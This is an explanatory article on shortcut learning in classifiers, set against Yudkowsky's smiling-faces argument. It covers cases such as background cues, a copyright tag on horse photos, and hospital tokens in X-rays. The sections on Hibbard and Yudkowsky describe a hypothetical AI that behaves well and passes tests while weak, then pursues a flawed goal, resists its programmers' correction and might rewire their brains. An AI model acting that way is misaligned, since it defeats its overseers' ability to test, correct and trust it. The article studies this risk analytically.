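# Shortcut learning and the smiling-faces argument: do classifiers learn the concepts their trainers intend?

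## What is the smiling-faces argument, and which of its claims can classifiers test?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system solves its training task by a rule other than the one its makers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions programs that recognise cows well on grass but not elsewhere, because they rely largely on the grass. The smiling-faces argument is about what this sort of mismatch could lead to in a sufficiently powerful system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, set it out most fully in the online essay *Magical Categories* (2008). He argued that a machine that learns "smile" from labelled pictures may end up with a different concept that fits the same pictures. If that concept then serves as the goal of a superhuman AI, the AI may fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley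 faces. People still disagree about how far the shortcuts researchers have since found support his argument, partly because it contains several claims and experiments can test only some of them.

### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs, such as photographs, to categories. Nobody knows how to write a rule for "smile" in terms of pixels, so programmers use supervised learning. They collect examples and label each one with the right answer. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels in these training data. Developers usually hold back a random part of the labelled collection, the test data, and try the finished classifier on it. This helps them detect one kind of failure, in which the program has in effect memorised its examples and cannot classify new photographs.

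A classifier can do well on new pictures that resemble its training pictures and still have learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy task. They trained a small neural network (layers of simple connected units, with connection strengths that training adjusts) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

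Shape was the intended feature, the property the trainers want the classifier to use. The link between position and label was a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. "Go by position" was a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when a spurious correlation no longer holds. When the researchers moved the shapes, they created a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Held-back test data come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious correlations, so a classifier that uses a shortcut can do as well on them as one that uses the intended rule.

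The pictures gave the toy network no reason to prefer position or shape. It learned position because of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit took input from every unit in the layer before it, so nothing in its design made a star in one corner resemble a star in another. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented this particular shortcut. Changing the learner can therefore change the rule it learns, even when the pictures and labels stay the same.

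### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

The smiles in the argument come from Bill Hibbard, who wrote about computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a hundred years and asked how to keep them safe. He distrusted rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, because he thought laws are always ambiguous and a super-intelligent lawyer might look for loopholes in them. He wanted instead to give the machines values, chiefly "unconditional love for all humans".

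Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard also suggested that machines could learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and treat the predictions as values too.

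Hibbard did see dangers in this. He warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that might reward actions that led to the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where they need it. But these warnings all concern what a machine does after it has recognised happiness. His column includes no comparable warning about how the machine recognises happiness.

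Yudkowsky criticised the recogniser. His chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses Hibbard's plan as an example of "technical failure", by which he means code that runs exactly as written but does something its author did not expect. He introduces the example with a story about US Army researchers who wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, they took 200 photographs, half of tanks among trees and half of trees only, and trained the network on fifty of each. It then classified the other hundred perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. All the researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

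Yudkowsky then imagined a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. He asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a human smile, and whether an AI whose goal was defined by that network would tile the galaxy with such pictures if it had the power.

The danger he described depends on a change of circumstances between training and use. While the AI is weak, it can produce what its network classifies as smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its programmers hoped and passes every test. Once it is smarter than they are and has its own nanotechnology, it can produce other things that its network also classifies as smiles. By then the programmers can no longer repair the goal, because an AI that intelligent may resist them and would probably win.

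He also anticipated the obvious reply that such an intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. He wrote that the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to look the code over and return it to the programmers if it seems wrong. Someone might build an AI that cares whether its code matches its makers' intentions, but that is a hard technical problem and can go wrong in its own ways. For example, if the programmers defined success as their own satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

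Hibbard had seen a draft of the chapter in June 2006, and the two men debated it on public mailing lists. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed anything like the Army's network. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and it will "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a page he put up for readers of the book, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario a contradiction because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

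In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused two abilities. The first is telling two things apart, which is trivial for image files because a program need only compare their ones and zeros. A superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a smile. The second is sorting things into "yes" and "no" the way a particular person would like, and the picture alone is not enough for that because nothing in it marks it as a good example. Yudkowsky illustrated this by reversing the tank story, so that the researchers wanted a weather detector but the network learned to spot tanks. Neither network is less intelligent than the other, so more computing power would not solve the problem. He said that "a neural network the size of a planet", given the same photographs, would have failed in the same way.

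This seems right as a reply to the charge of contradiction, but it works less well against what Hibbard wrote next. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard argued that people understand one another because they mostly agree on how to classify things. A sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people would therefore learn the human consensus, which Hibbard thought was perfectly clear on molecular smiley faces. This argument relies on people's continuing judgements as well as on intelligence, and those judgements can cover things that were missing from the original pictures.

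Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring by then. In a design he published in 2004, one set of learning processes kept updating the machine's recognition of people and their happiness, with human agreement as the reward. Another set learned behaviour, and its reward was happiness as the first set recognised it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He argued that the learned category would now be "agreement", and that tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping approval could pass for agreement just as the smiley faces passed for smiles. He had explained in an earlier reply, of 6 June 2006, why he thought later corrections would come too late. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so it never gets the feedback that they are not smiles. Once it can make them, their number outweighs the programmers' frowns. Hibbard's case therefore depends on people judging the strange examples early, while their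 judgement still changes what the machine does.

### The count and the two datasets

*Magical Categories* followed on 24 August 2008. In it, Yudkowsky supported his side of the dispute with a count from his earlier post *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number nearly 20,000 digits long. A concept here is a division of all those images into "yes" and "no". Each image can go either way, independently of the rest, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts.

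A three-pixel example shows why this matters. There are 8 possible images and 2^8 = 256 concepts. If a trainer labels five of the images, 2^3 = 8 concepts agree with all five labels, one for each way of labeling the other three images. For each unlabeled image, four of these concepts classify it as "yes" and four as "no". With any number of pixels and labels, the concepts that fit the labels split evenly in this way over every unlabeled image. A learner with no preference among concepts would therefore learn nothing about unlabeled images from its examples, and to pin down one concept for 256-by-256-pixel images it would need labels for all 2^65536 of them. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias.

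The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of those concepts pick out a patternless set of images, and no learner in practical use would arrive at one of them. The count doesn't show how many sensible concepts remain after the learner's bias rules out the patternless ones, or which of them training reaches, and the argument depends on both.

The essay's two little datasets bring the matter down to sensible concepts. The training set has three smiles with the label "plus". Under "minus" it has four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The AI then "grows up into a superintelligence" and meets eleven new things that have no labels. Yudkowsky compares two ways of sorting them:

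| New item | The sorting people want | Another that fits the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| One human smile | smile | smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | not a smile | smile |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | not a smile | not a smile |

Both columns agree with every label in the training set because it contains no molecular smiley faces. The same is true of any of the 2^11, or 2,048, possible ways of sorting the eleven items. The training data therefore don't determine which column the AI arrives at or which one is correct. The first depends on how the AI generalises from examples, and the second, according to Yudkowsky, depends on what people prefer.

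Yudkowsky's earlier version of the datasets, in the email of 12 June 2006, had only dogs, cats, boats and cars under "minus", so "any human face" would have fitted the labels as well as "smile" did. The frowns he added in 2008 rule out that reading. A single molecular smiley face under "minus" would likewise rule out the reading he was worried about, at least for things very like that face. This would not have reassured Yudkowsky much, because he held that people have not imagined most of the borderline cases the future could hold and so cannot put them into the training set.

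He went further, arguing that in some cases the labels do not contain the information a learner needs. If a consideration never came up while someone was labelling, no learner can recover it from the labels. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so nobody sorting the pictures would have needed the moral considerations that her case raises. Smiles pose a similar problem, because what counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the labelling. A person sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but the same person would reject a painted or molecular smile if asked what a superintelligence ought to bring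 about.

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that Hibbard succeeds completely, and that the AI has a concept that covers every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and excludes every one he wouldn't. Even then, he argues, the AI would behave well only while it was weak. Later it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies.

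### Where the tank story came from

Yudkowsky said in both texts that he could not find an original source for the tank story, and people who looked later did not find one either. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman (2015) traced it to a 1992 paper by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research, who called it a "legend" and gave no reference. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that same year in nearly the same words, but without the words "the legend of".

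The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a much longer search, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story from 25 years of lectures, textbooks and web pages. They disagree on almost every detail. The tanks were in sunlight in Dreyfus's version but under cloud in Yudkowsky's. In other versions, the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, or on a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In some, the network was supposed to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. No version can be traced to a report by anyone who was there, and Gwern concludes that the incident probably never happened.

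The story has a likely origin, though. In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that he was its source. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so perhaps the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone ever checked. On Gwern's account, people retelling the story turned a good question from the audience into a statement of fact.

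Gwern also has a candidate for the talk. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked at Philco-Ford on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would help explain why no rebuttal ever appeared. The group's image processing also removed the overall level of brightness, so their system probably could not have made the mistake in the story. The link between Fredkin's remark and Kanal's project is guesswork, based on matching dates and subjects and on one man's memory of an afternoon half a century before. The negative finding is much firmer, because so many people have told the story and so many have tried to source it.

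Yudkowsky's reasoning about possible concepts does not depend on the tank story. But the story was the only example he gave of training that actually produced the wrong rule, and without it, that part of his case has no evidence until someone supplies a real example.

### Five claims, and what an experiment could do with them

Yudkowsky did not separate his points, and readers still disagree about exactly what he meant in 2008. Distinguishing five claims helps, because a person can accept some and reject others.

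*Ambiguity* is the claim that the labels fit many concepts. Taken over all possible concepts, it is a theorem, so no experiment could refute it. The interesting version is that the labels in a real dataset, such as a set of cow photographs or chest X-rays, also fit a sensible rival concept that a learner might plausibly find. Researchers can test this by looking for a cue that correlates with the label and measuring how well a classifier does with only that cue.

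*Selection* is the claim that the learner's bias may pick out an unintended concept, and that test data from the same source will not show it. Classifier experiments suit this claim best of the five. As with the stars and moons, researchers can train a model in the ordinary way, then test it on inputs where the intended feature and the suspected cue point to different answers. By changing the model, the amount of data or its variety, they can also find out how often models learn an unintended concept and what makes this rarer. If ordinary training on broad data nearly always produced models that used the intended feature, selection would remain a logical possibility but would not be much of a worry.

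*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a stronger version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which the shortcut doesn't have to fit the data as well as the intended concept does. It draws on a theory of Bayesian learning which predicts that learning can sometimes favor a simpler, less accurate model over an accurate but more complex one. The paper applies this to AI systems meant to follow human values, and argues that many sets of training data may lead them to simplistic and dangerous solutions.

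Experiments can only partly test *value-dependence*, the claim that the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on human values and so the data do not settle new cases. Researchers can show a classifier unfamiliar borderline cases and compare its answers with people's. Agreement is some evidence that the classifier has learned where people draw the boundary. But where people would themselves have to argue the case out, as they did over Schiavo, there is no agreed answer to score a model against. Most shortcut experiments also use categories in which values hardly matter. Everybody agrees that a cow on a beach is a cow, so researchers who find and fix a classifier's failure to recognize one learn little about concepts whose boundaries depend on values.

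*Search* is the claim that a powerful optimiser will find the cases where the learned concept and the intended one differ. An ordinary test cannot check this claim, because a classifier only receives pictures and cannot search for unusual ones. But experimenters can add the search. They can run a program that repeatedly alters an image to raise the classifier's score, or train a second system to earn high scores from the first. If the score rises while people see no smile, or no improvement, the search has found a case where the two concepts differ. These experiments test the claim at a modest scale. They do not show whether an AI with its own nanotechnology would do the same with matter, or whether it would behave well until it could.

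The last claim, *wrong target*, is that even a perfect smile detector would make a bad goal. It assumes the classifier is fully accurate, so measurements of accuracy can't count for or against it. The claim is about what people want and what a powerful agent would do with a goal that falls short of that, so someone could accept it while believing that modern classifiers learn exactly what their trainers intend. Hibbard himself accepted a version of it in 2001, when he warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might bring about the deaths of unhappy people. This could happen even if the machine measured happiness perfectly.

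## What have classifiers been found to use instead of the intended feature?

The tank story probably never happened, but researchers have since found real classifiers doing what it describes. The best-documented cases date from 2016 to 2021, so most of the models are small by today's standards. The cases involve photographs, medical scans and text, and in nearly all of them the classifier had done well on held-out test data.

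If accuracy falls on data from a new place, the classifier may have relied on a shortcut, but the new data may also just be harder. Changing only the suspected cue and checking whether the classifier's answer changes gives stronger evidence.

### Backgrounds

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave the best-known example, a cow that a program recognises on grass but not on a beach. They ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For the two photographs taken by the sea, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". The three photographs were only an illustration, and the paper's experiment was about wild animals.

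That experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background barely changes from one picture to the next, and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They started with a network pretrained on large, broad data and trained it further on pictures from ten of those places. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten places on other days, and at nine new places. On pictures that contained an animal, its first answer was wrong 19% of the time at the familiar places and 41% of the time at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the difference.

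The researchers also cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained a classifier on the cropped pictures. Removing most of the background more than halved the errors, but the error rate was still 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, so background can't be the whole explanation. A new place also brings a different camera, angle and lighting, and this experiment does not separate their effects. Using four times as many pictures from the same ten places raised accuracy on the cropped animals at new places only from 80.6% to 83.4%. *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model meant to cope with a change of region, tests it on these pictures and on others from the African savanna.

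Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by swapping it. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish. They then made two versions of each test picture by cutting out the object and pasting it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a class picked at random. Both versions have rough edges from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the models depended on a background of the right class.

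Models trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds were random, and models trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22. ResNet-50, a widely used design, fell from 82% to 76% after training on all of ImageNet and from 90% to 76% after training on the nine classes. The drops show that these models used the background, but they still classified most images correctly, so they used the object too. Their failure was milder than that of the stars-and-moons network, whose accuracy fell to chance.

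Xiao and colleagues also tested something close to the ambiguity claim, that the labels in a real dataset fit a sensible rival concept. They trained models on pictures with the object removed, and these models classified roughly 40 to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ImageNet therefore contain a good deal of information about the label, though a rule based on them alone would get many of the labels wrong.

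For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a model answer with the background's class instead of the object's. This often-quoted figure from the paper is a worst case, because they tried many backgrounds on each object. Still, a single insect background made one model answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Relying on the background can be reasonable. People do it too, and may need to when an animal is blurred or half hidden. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models were better at using backgrounds but less easily misled by them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses the same basic method, pasting cut-out objects onto plain black, plain white or random-noise backgrounds to isolate what the object contributes to recognition.

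The most popular example of a classifier relying on backgrounds, a network that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, was made bad on purpose. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built it for *Why Should I Trust You?* to test whether explanations from their method, LIME, would help people notice a bad classifier. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simpler, readable model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. After seeing the explanations, almost everyone identified the snow, and trust in the classifier dropped. The story is usually retold as an accident, as in a 2017 article quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The experiment is good evidence that explanations help people catch a shortcut, but it is not evidence that researchers ever trained a snow detector by accident.

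### A tag on the horse photographs

In one case that researchers had not set up, the unintended feature was a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics over small patches of a picture and classifies the result. The other was a deep (many-layered) neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 respectively. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards ranking the pictures with horses above the rest.

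The researchers then used a technique that works backwards from a classifier's score and divides it among the pixels, producing a heatmap of where the score came from. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs carried a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. People had used the collection for almost ten years without noticing the tags.

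Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag to identify horses. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

Two classifiers with nearly the same score on horses had learned different rules, which could not be detected from the scores. The difference came from the learners, but not necessarily from their design, because the deep network had also been trained on ImageNet. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to that broader training.

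The Fisher-vector classifier used more than the tag to recognise horses. The researchers wrote a program to group its heatmaps and found four ways it recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other signs of show jumping. The classifier also recognised boats largely by the water under them, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

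The deep network also used a shortcut, treating strips of plain blue at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at their edges, which produced these strips in aeroplane photographs. When they changed how they filled the edges, the network's output changed a lot. They had missed the shortcut when looking through heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand, and found it only with the grouping program.

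### Which hospital took the X-ray

Medical images carry many traces of where they come from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

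A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It scored higher on the combined set because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's.

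The hospital alone is a strong predictor of pneumonia in the two collections. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. If you draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule scores the one with pneumonia higher with a probability of about 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73. In another quarter of cases, both come from the same hospital, and these ties count half, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test data and got 0.861.

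A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, on average nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

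To test whether networks exploited this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
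| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates became more unequal, it did better at those hospitals but no better in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures there are rough, and the apparent decline within the last column could be chance. The gap between the last two columns in the unequal sets is too large to be chance.

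Geirhos and colleagues describe the pneumonia model as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That goes too far, because the network had learned something about pneumonia. In Indiana, recognising the hospital could not separate patients with pneumonia from patients without it, yet the network trained on both collections still scored 0.815 there. Networks trained on one hospital's X-rays scored only 0.725 and 0.756. However, the network's score on X-rays from the collections it was trained on greatly overstated how well it could detect pneumonia.

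Testing at another hospital will not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to detect tubes and do well at any hospital that treats patients in the usual way. It would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

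Classifiers that researchers proposed for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a more extreme case. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and their adviser Su-In Lee examined them (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Because X-rays of the new disease were scarce, developers had taken all their positive cases from one collection and all their negative cases from another. A classifier could therefore get every training label right by recognising the collection. DeGrave's team trained networks in the same way. The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from the same collections, but their accuracy halved on X-rays from elsewhere. Heatmaps highlighted text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position.

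An unlucky training run does not explain this. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built hundreds of variants of a representative model, partly because chance in training can produce different models from the same instructions. They also trained networks on X-rays from a single region, expecting fewer misleading cues, but performance on outside X-rays dropped just as much.

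It is much less clear whether such shortcuts have affected patients. In 2021 DeGrave thought that clinical use of these COVID-19 models was "rare or nonexistent". At least one of them, COVID-Net, had gone to several hospitals, but possibly only for research. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported that a COVID-19 model reached an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year later. The drop could have many causes, since the patients and their treatment also changed during the pandemic, so it does not by itself point to a shortcut. All three medical studies tested research models, so they don't show how often the products that hospitals use today rely on shortcuts.

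### Words that give away the answer

Researchers found shortcuts in natural language inference, a popular test of language understanding. A program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave premises to online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

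The workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the correct labels in them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can do the task as intended without the premise, yet the classifier chose the right label for 67% of SNLI examples, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it was right for 52 to 54% of examples, compared with 35%.

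Many of the clues came from workers saving effort. They could write a false hypothesis most easily by adding "nobody" or "no", and could easily write a true one by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this, because their example of a true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true hypothesis. The word "cat" became a sign of a false one, probably because many premises described pictures of dogs.

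This proves that a shortcut was available, but not that the leading models used it. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test into an easy part, which their simple classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three leading models got 93% of the easy part right and 73% of the hard part. The drop suggests that the models relied heavily on the clues, but 73% is still far better than guessing among three answers, so they had learned more than the clues.

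Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. The size of the problem seems to depend on how people write the sentences. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, a model given only the hypothesis got about 60% right on sentences by ordinary writers, and its performance was up to 14% lower on sentences by experts. But the training data included no expert sentences, so those sentences may contain different clues that the model had no chance to learn.

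McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis is usually true, so a program can do well by checking for shared words. This rule fails when word order matters. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They wrote templates for sentence pairs like this one and used them to generate a test called HANS, which has 30,000 examples. Half of the examples break the rule or one of two narrower versions of it.

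Four models that did well on MultiNLI's own test mostly scored under 10% on the pairs that break the rule, where guessing would get 50%. This is stronger evidence of the shortcut than a drop to chance would be, because the models were wrong in the way the shortcut predicts rather than at random. People do not make the same mistake. Online workers got 76% of a sample right, and they made errors about as often on pairs that follow the rule as on pairs that break it.

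The shared-words rule did not fit all of MultiNLI's training data, which has 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. About half of the contradicting examples have a "not" or similar word in the premise only, so a model could handle them with another simple rule and keep the first. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the rest were too rare to matter. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test.

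One of the four models, BERT, comes close to illustrating Yudkowsky's distinction between telling two things apart and sorting them the way people want. Earlier grammar tests had shown that BERT, then a leading language model, could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object. But it got 0% right when the premise and hypothesis differed only in that the subject and object had swapped places. BERT very probably had the information it needed, but its training on MultiNLI had not led it to use that information for this task.

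### Rats, a horse and a common description

By 2020 researchers in several fields had described such failures under different names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues proposed treating them as one phenomenon and sorting decision rules by the tests they pass. Of the many rules that fit the training data, some only memorise it and fail on held-out data from the same source. Shortcuts and the intended rule both work on the held-out data, but only the intended rule still works after a distribution shift.

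This way of sorting rules is useful but slightly oversimplifies the real cases. Most of the models above mixed the intended feature with other cues, so they lost only some of their accuracy. Whether a rule keeps working also depends on how the data shift. A chest tube detector would still work at another hospital but fail in the emergency department. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that people decide which rule is the intended one.

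They also point out that a model that has learned a shortcut does generalise to new inputs, but in a direction its makers did not intend. For example, image networks classify certain abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty, although people see no guitar there. The networks seem to have learned to detect some pattern that guitars have, which worked well on photographs of guitars.

Animals also learn cues other than the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned to get through a maze, apparently by small differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a conversation that one of the paper's authors had in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration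 than as evidence.

The most famous case is the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that he was responding to subtle facial expressions of the person asking, and could not answer when he couldn't see the face. Similarly, students can memorize a chapter and do well on a multiple-choice exam without being able to apply any of it to a new problem.

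Morgan's Canon is a rule in psychology against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a simpler process would explain it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with machines. Researchers should not take a good score as proof of the ability a test was supposed to measure if a shortcut would account for the score.

### How close the cases come to the smiling faces

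Good test scores hid the wrong rule in these classifiers, as they do for the AI in Yudkowsky's argument. The Fisher-vector classifier's score on horses gave no sign of the tag, and the pneumonia network's 0.931 gave no sign of the hospitals. This is evidence for the selection claim, but it does not establish how often learners pick out an unintended concept, because researchers mostly looked where they already suspected a shortcut. The experiments with swapped backgrounds come closer to a survey because they covered a range of standard models. Those models relied only partly on the background.

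The misleading cues in these cases were all present in the training data, and people found them with ordinary checks. They edited a photograph, obtained X-rays from a third hospital, or wrote sentences in which the cue suggested the wrong answer. Some cues took years to find, but nothing prevented anyone from looking. By contrast, the training set in Yudkowsky's example contains no molecular smiley faces, and the AI passes every check until it is too powerful for its makers to correct.

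The mistakes also differ in kind. A copyright tag is not part of a horse, and a metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but a smiley face has the curved mouth that makes people see a smile. An AI that counted it as a smile might have learned roughly the right feature and then applied it to something its trainers would have excluded. The abstract patterns that networks classify as guitars are the closest of these cases to the smiley face, because the training data contained nothing like them either.

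## Do image networks recognise objects by their texture?

Some cues a network can use are part of the object itself, such as an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. A network that recognised elephants by their skin would be right about nearly every ordinary photograph, but its category would differ from the human one because people rely mostly on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that standard convolutional networks (CNNs) tend to rely on texture in this way. This became one of the most influential findings about how machine vision differs from human vision. Since 2025, two research teams have argued that the experiment's design exaggerated the difference.

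### The cat with elephant skin

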